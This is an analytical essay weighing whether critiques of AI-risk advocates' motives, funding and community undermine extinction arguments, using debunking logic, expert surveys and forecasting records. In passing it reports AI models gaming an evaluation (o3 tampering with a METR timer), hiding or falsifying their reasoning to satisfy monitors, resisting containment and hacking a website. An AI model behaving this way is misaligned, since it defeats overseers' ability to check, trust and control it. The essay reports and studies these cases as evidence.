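James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence a strategy for power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, he observes that some of the loudest warnings come from people building the technology they warn about. He argues that they make themselves indispensable by presenting themselves as reluctant guardians. Governments then have to consult them, investors have to fund them, and ordinary regulation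 looks trivial beside the survival of the species.

There is plenty of evidence that people can warn about AI while building a business on it. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and announced his own AI company that July. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that would make AI safe for humanity. By the time O'Sullivan wrote, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it and some estimates valued it at $500 billion.

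O'Sullivan relies most on the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it doubted his honesty. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. O'Sullivan concludes that it was only ever about profit, not saving humanity. The episode does show that the investors had more power than the board. But the directors had been willing to damage a very valuable company, which is hard to explain if concern about AI was only ever a way of making money.

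O'Sullivan also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm monitors. Cegłowski had made the same point by imagining atomic scientists so worried about the atmosphere that they forgot they were building a bomb. As evidence, O'Sullivan says that governments have written their strongest rules for powerful future systems. His American example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which put its heaviest obligations on the developers of very large models. President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, eleven months before the essay appeared. The order was also one of the few rules that AI companies faced, and fear of superintelligence had motivated it, which counts against the idea that this fear was protecting them from regulation.

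O'Sullivan's criticism of predictions is stronger. He says that since the mid-twentieth century, experts have been promising human-level AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to attract investment but too distant for anyone to be held to it. That criticism was fair for decades, but it has become much less convincing as AI systems have begun to do work that until recently only the best specialists could do.

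The linguist Emily Bender, in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the term as marketing from the beginning. John McCarthy and his colleagues chose it for a 1955 funding proposal because they needed one label for several unrelated projects and wanted to distance themselves from Wiener. Bender says companies still benefit from it, because a single name for programs that fold proteins, play chess and translate languages suggests that one flexible mind does all of this, when engineers built each system for its own purpose.

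This is true of the protein and chess programs, but it no longer describes the leading language models well. Although the label may have started as salesmanship, it fits the products better now that the same model can translate a letter, prove a theorem and complete a freelance design job.

Bender's strongest examples concern responsibility. In September 2025 the Albanian government announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide who won public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that such decisions need judgement, and that politicians who hand them over are avoiding work that voters elected them to do. People who fear an AI takeover would object to Diella too, since they also worry that officials will give authority to machines that nobody can hold to account.

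One objection to the claim about profit is that many of the people who warn about AI are asking governments to stop the companies. MIRI wants a worldwide halt. Hinton, who had quit Google to speak freely, and Bengio signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Brennan notes that even Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so Torres and Yudkowsky want much the same policy.

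The claim therefore fits one kind of warning much better than another. It is convenient for the head of an AI company to believe that AI is dangerous and that responsible people like them should therefore build it first, but not to believe that nobody should build it. Turing and Wiener, who also warned about AI, had no AI company to promote.

A sincere warning can still help the AI industry by accident. An investor who hears that a machine might be powerful enough to destroy the world may reasonably conclude that it could also do routine work such as accounting. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. If Altman is right, the warnings helped AI developers against Yudkowsky's wishes.

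### Who joins the field

A computer science student who wants to do some good might join a student society, read *Superintelligence*, find online forums where people debate the future of AI, and decide to make a career of reducing its risks. She might then take a job building language models at a technology company and spend her spare time reading papers on the forums about how to make such models safer. She may later realise that a single community has shaped major decisions in her life and is now shaping what journalists and politicians think about AI.

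In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study the habits and institutions through which the AI safety community decides what it knows, which sociologists call its epistemic culture. They analyse the community's web forums and careers advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers and its prize competitions. They conclude that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. The forums attract people who go on to write the research, and the research gives the forums more to discuss.

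Money has strengthened the cycle. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the Future Fund, which gave grants to many of the community's organisations until his exchange went bankrupt later that year. O'Sullivan describes a similar route into government, quoting Jason Matheny, a former head of an American intelligence research agency, on how effective altruists could "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions".

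This is good evidence that the community is organised, well connected and keen to grow, but weaker evidence that the field selects people who already agree. The imaginary student starts out curious and becomes convinced, perhaps because her friends were persuasive and perhaps because their arguments were good. Ahmed and colleagues also didn't study other communities in the same depth, such as the researchers who concentrate on the present harms of AI, so they can't show that this one is more closed than its rivals. Brennan observes that every social movement does much of what Torres finds sinister about these groups, such as raising money, meeting officials and learning to talk to journalists.

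The critics have a community too. Ahmed and colleagues published their paper in the same journal special issue as Gebru and Torres. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors' complaint that a few rich industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science journals can publish. The editors thought computer science had shut them out, so they published elsewhere.

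Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about extinction once built their own intellectual community outside the universities. This helped them avoid some of academia's bad habits, but they may also have missed out on some of its strengths, such as having to satisfy reviewers who don't share their assumptions. When someone posted the opening of Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, it received three comments, mostly about the length of the paper's paragraphs.

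*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which reports interviews with 17 specialists about how human-level AI might go wrong, gives a less uniform picture of the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong aims. But the interviewers found more opposition to this view than they had expected, and the specialists disagreed about many important questions. Seventeen people are too few to show how common each opinion is, but the interviews do show that some people who work in AI safety reject its best-known argument.

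Sun's reporting is the closest thing to newer fieldwork. She has gone to the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI researchers and interviewed many of them off the record. She found that many of the people building AI expect it to put huge numbers of people out of work, and some think it might kill everyone, but they are building it anyway. This complicates the idea that the companies simply hire believers in safety, because people who agree about the danger evidently don't all respond to it in the same way. Ahmed has since turned to the wider stories that people tell about AI, including the race between nations. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* describes her view that such stories are political and that they are powerful partly because they are familiar.

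The claim about recruitment applies less to Turing, Wiener, Hinton and Bengio than the other four claims do. Ahmed and colleagues date the community to the early 2000s. By then Turing and Wiener were long dead, and Hinton and Bengio were working on neural networks in ordinary university departments. Hinton and Bengio were already well known when they began to warn about extinction, and they didn't need the community's approval or grants. They may still have picked up some of its arguments, because a well-funded group that has spent twenty years refining its case will supply much of the vocabulary for anyone who starts to worry later.

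A closed community does the most harm when no outside evidence can prove it wrong. In 2016, Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of the time. Researchers can now test parts of it on real systems. When METR caught OpenAI's o3 tampering with a timer, people outside the community could look at what the model had done and decide for themselves how worried to be.

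## Whether facts about the arguers count against the argument

Anyone who rejects the argument about AI risk solely because of the five claims about the researchers commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief because of its origin. The German chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Benzene molecules are rings, even though daydreaming is an unreliable way to work out chemical structures.

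Swoboda and colleagues set out step by step the popular complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Its conclusion is only that the talk distracts people, so it could be true even if AI were going to cause human extinction. They also find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment. They think ChatGPT probably attracted the investment, and that faster development then gave people more reason to worry.

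### What a debunking argument has to show

A careful critic can use facts about the arguers without committing the fallacy. A debunking argument claims only that the people who hold a belief have no good reason to, so the belief may still be true. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that they have taken the pill, and can't remember reading about the battle, should stop trusting the belief until they check a history book, even though the belief is true.

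The critic has to show that:

- some particular cause produced the belief;
- the same cause would have produced it even if it were false;
- the believers have no independent evidence for it.

Critics of the argument about AI risk have proposed causes for people's belief in it, but none fits everyone from Turing to the head of an AI company. Each time a critic has to find a new cause for a new believer, it becomes more likely that some people believe the argument because they found it convincing.

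It is also hard to show that the belief would have arisen anyway, because nobody can observe how many people would fear AI if it were harmless. But one can check whether people's views change when the evidence does. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades without raising a public alarm. His temperament and background were the same in 2023, when he began to warn about them because language models had become much more capable than he had expected.

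Yudkowsky is a harder case. He co-founded what is now MIRI in 2000 to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, and later decided that it would probably be lethal. If science fiction explains his early enthusiasm, something else must explain why he changed his mind. But he changed it by reasoning about machines that didn't exist, and nothing he has seen since has made him much less worried.

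There is now some independent evidence. Machines have proved famous conjectures, which is good evidence that they can outdo people at some difficult kinds of thinking, and the model that tampered with METR's timer is modest evidence that training can produce aims nobody intended. Neither comes close to supporting MIRI's near-certainty of extinction. That confidence still depends on a long chain of reasoning, so a debunking argument can damage it more than any other part of MIRI's case.

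### How much a biased endorsement is worth

Suppose a reader who can't judge the technical arguments thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will be catastrophic, or odds of 1 to 9. A group of specialists then announces that it will be catastrophic. The reader's new odds should be the old odds multiplied by the probability that the group would say this if it were true, divided by the probability that the group would say it if it were false.

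| Probability of endorsing a true claim | Probability of endorsing a false claim | The odds multiply by | The reader's 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |

If a reader gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 9. If a group would endorse the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false, its endorsement only moves the odds to 1 to 8. If the group would be equally likely to endorse the claim either way, the reader should stay at 10 per cent. Bias can make an endorsement worthless, but the endorsement is evidence against the claim only if the group endorses false claims more readily than true ones.

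A biased group's dissent is stronger evidence than its agreement. If the same group declined to endorse the claim, the odds that the claim is true would halve (0.1 ÷ 0.2), and the reader's estimate would fall from 10 per cent to about 5.

The number of people endorsing a claim matters only if they made up their minds separately. Ten independent endorsements that each multiply the odds by 1.125 would together multiply them by about 3.2, taking the reader from 10 to 27 per cent. If nine of the ten people had taken the tenth's word for it, all ten would count as one. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that millions of people saw. Within two days, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) had collected warnings from nine AI experts. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano,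 who now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Christiano had been writing about such risks for years, so he wasn't just taking Coxon's word for them. But many of these experts had read the same arguments and worked at the same few companies, so their nine warnings count for less than nine independent ones.

The same discount applies to sceptics. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg as one, and he was then president of global affairs at Meta, which had plenty to lose from strict rules on AI. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. Academics who study the present harms of AI compete for attention and grants with people who study extinction, and anyone who has spent a career calling neural networks superficial has a reputation to protect. Suppose sceptics would dismiss the danger with probability 0.9 if it were unreal and 0.8 if it were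 real. Their dismissal then divides the odds that it is real by 1.125. A reader who hears from both groups returns to 10 per cent and still has to assess the arguments.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for either side, and most people who accuse the other side of bias don't try to estimate them.

### Distrusting arguments that one cannot check

Cegłowski drew on Scott Alexander's 2013 blog post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. It begins with a friend in business complaining that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that anyone who hears a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander decided that most people are right not to do this, because a skilled crackpot will sound as convincing to them as an expert when they know little about the subject.

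If a person would find the case for a claim convincing with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim was true, being convinced is no evidence that it is true, and they should go back to whatever they believed before hearing the case.

The policy protects people from cults and swindlers, but it would lead them to dismiss a true warning just as readily. It also doesn't tell them which earlier belief to go back to. Cegłowski's earlier belief is roughly that the world will carry on as usual and that people with elaborate reasons for expecting otherwise tend to be wrong. That rule has worked well for UFOs, but it has been a poor guide to mathematics in 2026.

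Reassuring arguments can also be too clever to check. Chollet's essay against the intelligence explosion cited a real theorem, and only readers who understood the theorem could see that it didn't support him. Anyone who distrusts Bostrom's reasoning because it is too clever to check should have distrusted Chollet's too.

Alexander's policy is for people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field, and it makes less sense for someone who knows enough to find the mistakes. Alexander evidently thinks he can judge the arguments about AI, since he has put figures on the chance of extinction. People who can't judge them might reasonably ask what AI researchers think.

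### What surveys of AI researchers found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many respondents thought very good and very bad outcomes were both quite possible. Of those who expected advanced AI to do more harm than good, 59 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes.

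The researchers' answers about timing depended heavily on how the question was worded. They gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than researchers had said in 2022. But when asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave even odds that machines could fully automate all of them by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

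Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, so 38 per cent of respondents is about 6 per cent of everyone invited. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post by Grace, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't answer.

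A University College London team surveyed AI researchers in summer 2024 for *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Asked which one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent named an existential risk. This can be consistent with the other survey, because a researcher could think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Both sides of the debate can quote a true figure about what AI researchers think, so readers need to know what question the researchers were asked.

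AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next wave of Grace's survey, from 2024, and its subtitle describes AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents' median estimate was that AI would not solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054, but it did so in September 2026. Because they were off by 28 years on a question close to their own work, they deserve only limited trust on whether machines will seize power, where they have less expertise.

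*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that the concern extends well beyond the community around MIRI, although a researcher could want to slow down because of jobs or fraud without expecting extinction.

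### Why the two sides disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe). The experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

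Field takes the link between knowing the arguments and worrying about AI as a reason to explain the ideas better. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out. Astrologers know far more about astrology than astronomers do, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Still, a sceptic who has never heard of instrumental convergence can't have rejected it for a good reason, so their confidence is weak evidence against the argument.

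The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether engaging with the other side's arguments would help. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposite views. The worried group were specialists, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events), had a median estimate of 0.12 per cent.

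The participants read and debated each other's arguments, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither side moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether testers would discover that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

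Neither ignorance of the other side's case nor different expectations about the next few years explains that gap. The groups differed more about the longer term and about how readily the world changes drastically. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind in that time, and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

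This is awkward for both sides. At least one group held a badly wrong belief that weeks of good counterarguments barely changed, as a debunker would expect, but the study can't show which group.

### Whose forecasts came true

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions from the 18 months before October 2026 with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that anything the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

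| What people forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

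Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. He had given AI a 7 per cent chance of making the kind of mathematical breakthrough that came in 2026 by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. Of the five forecasts it had settled by August, four had failed, including Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, all because progress was slower than predicted. But the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, whereas Todd mostly used the typical answers of large groups. The ledger's selection favors hype, and five forecasts are too few to show much about a whole field.

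In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts from *AI 2027*. They found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. They had overestimated the pace, but by much less than most other forecasters had underestimated it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts, and we can do a similar calculation with its results as with the endorsements. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the quarter of the experts who expected most from AI gave an 81 per cent chance that it would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the quarter who expected least gave 30 per cent. Now that AI has done this, the odds that the first group understands AI progress better should go up by a factor of 81 ÷ 30, or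 2.7, which makes this much stronger evidence than an endorsement from a biased group.

Some sceptics have changed their forecasts, and by spring 2026 superforecasters had become bolder than experts in at least one forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, the median superforecaster expected it by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

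Even an institute that runs a panel well can misdescribe what the panel measured. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was certain that progress would be fairly quick might still expect only 23 per cent of colleagues to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its wording after critics noticed the error, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

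### From forecasting progress to forecasting catastrophe

A good record of predicting AI progress is evidence about premises 2 and 4, which concern how capable machines become and how fast. It is much weaker evidence about whether ability brings power or whether machines will have harmful aims. Two people could have predicted every result in Todd's table even if one expected the machines to be obedient and the other expected them to kill everyone.

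One result in Todd's scoring slightly favours the sceptics. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they correctly expected it to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, though the effects may only be delayed.

Many sceptics who underestimated progress should still be more worried than they were. Suppose a sceptic thought there was a 10 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI by 2040 and a 5 per cent chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe, for an overall risk of 0.5 per cent. A worried colleague puts the same two chances at 80 and 50 per cent, for a risk of 40 per cent. If recent progress persuades the sceptic to accept the colleague's 80 per cent, the sceptic's estimate of the risk rises eightfold, to 4 per cent. That is still a tenth of the colleague's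 estimate. The rest of the gap comes from their disagreement about whether such AI would cause a catastrophe, and the record of forecasts of progress is not evidence about that.

A debate in November 2026 between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil was similar. Patel (2026), who published it as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, says they disagreed mainly about timing. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. They also disagreed about how well such machines would treat people, and about whether it matters that today's AI systems mostly seem nice. It will be clear by 2029 who was closer on timing, but even if it was Kokotajlo, he could still be wrong about how the machines behave.

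Nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't count for much either way, since hardly anyone predicted one would happen by 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent. The title of his 2026 essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, describes the problem with checking that figure. Readers can at least score forecasters on the steps that would come before a takeover, such as whether models learn to deceive the people testing them.

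### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel's change of view is a useful test of whether beliefs about AI follow the evidence, because he had been hard to convince. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he says AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

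Progress in mathematics was one of his main reasons. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that by August its Claude models were leading more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

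New evidence in the second half of 2026 probably accounts for most of Patel's change of mind. A debunker could instead point to the company he keeps. Patel had spent months debating the question with people who expected superintelligence soon, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, for helping with the essay. But he had also interviewed Yudkowsky in 2023 and two of the *AI 2027* writers in 2025 without adopting such short timelines.

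Some of Patel's critics mixed personal remarks with better points. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he discusses a reader called Jim, who asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI all day. Jim did, and was seeing nothing like what the essay described. The jab is irrelevant, but Jim's experience is evidence. Patel accepts it and agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He replies that machines can get good at AI research unusually easily, because so many of its results can be measured, and that those machines would then build others that are better at everything else. If he is right, Jim and his colleagues could notice very little until quite late.

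Patel changed his mind about timing, but he didn't withdraw his argument from May that power comes mostly from authority and trust, and the new evidence didn't require him to.

### The fears of people inside the companies

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

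A reporter can easily find two dozen worried people in companies this large. If the two firms had 6,000 employees between them and only 1 per cent were frightened, that would still be 60 people. The article is good evidence that serious fear exists inside the companies, but readers can't infer much from it about how common that fear is.

The suspicion that such warnings are marketing doesn't fit these employees well. A company can't easily sell a model that its own staff call too dangerous to release, and some of them want to halt the work that pays them. If alarm were a sales technique, executives would probably sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon, a former employee, said that many of them instead soften their language for the press and admit to fear in person. That is one person's account, and it supports only their sincerity, which doesn't show that they are right, since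 people who took Joyce's pill would also be sincere.

The insiders differ from other arguers because they have seen systems that nobody outside can test. Mills points to public signs that these systems are powerful, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. She also reports that unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The hack is more relevant to the insiders' fears than the proof because it is evidence about control as well as ability.

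Neither company told Mills that its staff were wrong. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. Outsiders would learn more about whether the fear is justified from the test results than from anyone's motives. The companies could let independent testers examine the models and publish what they find.
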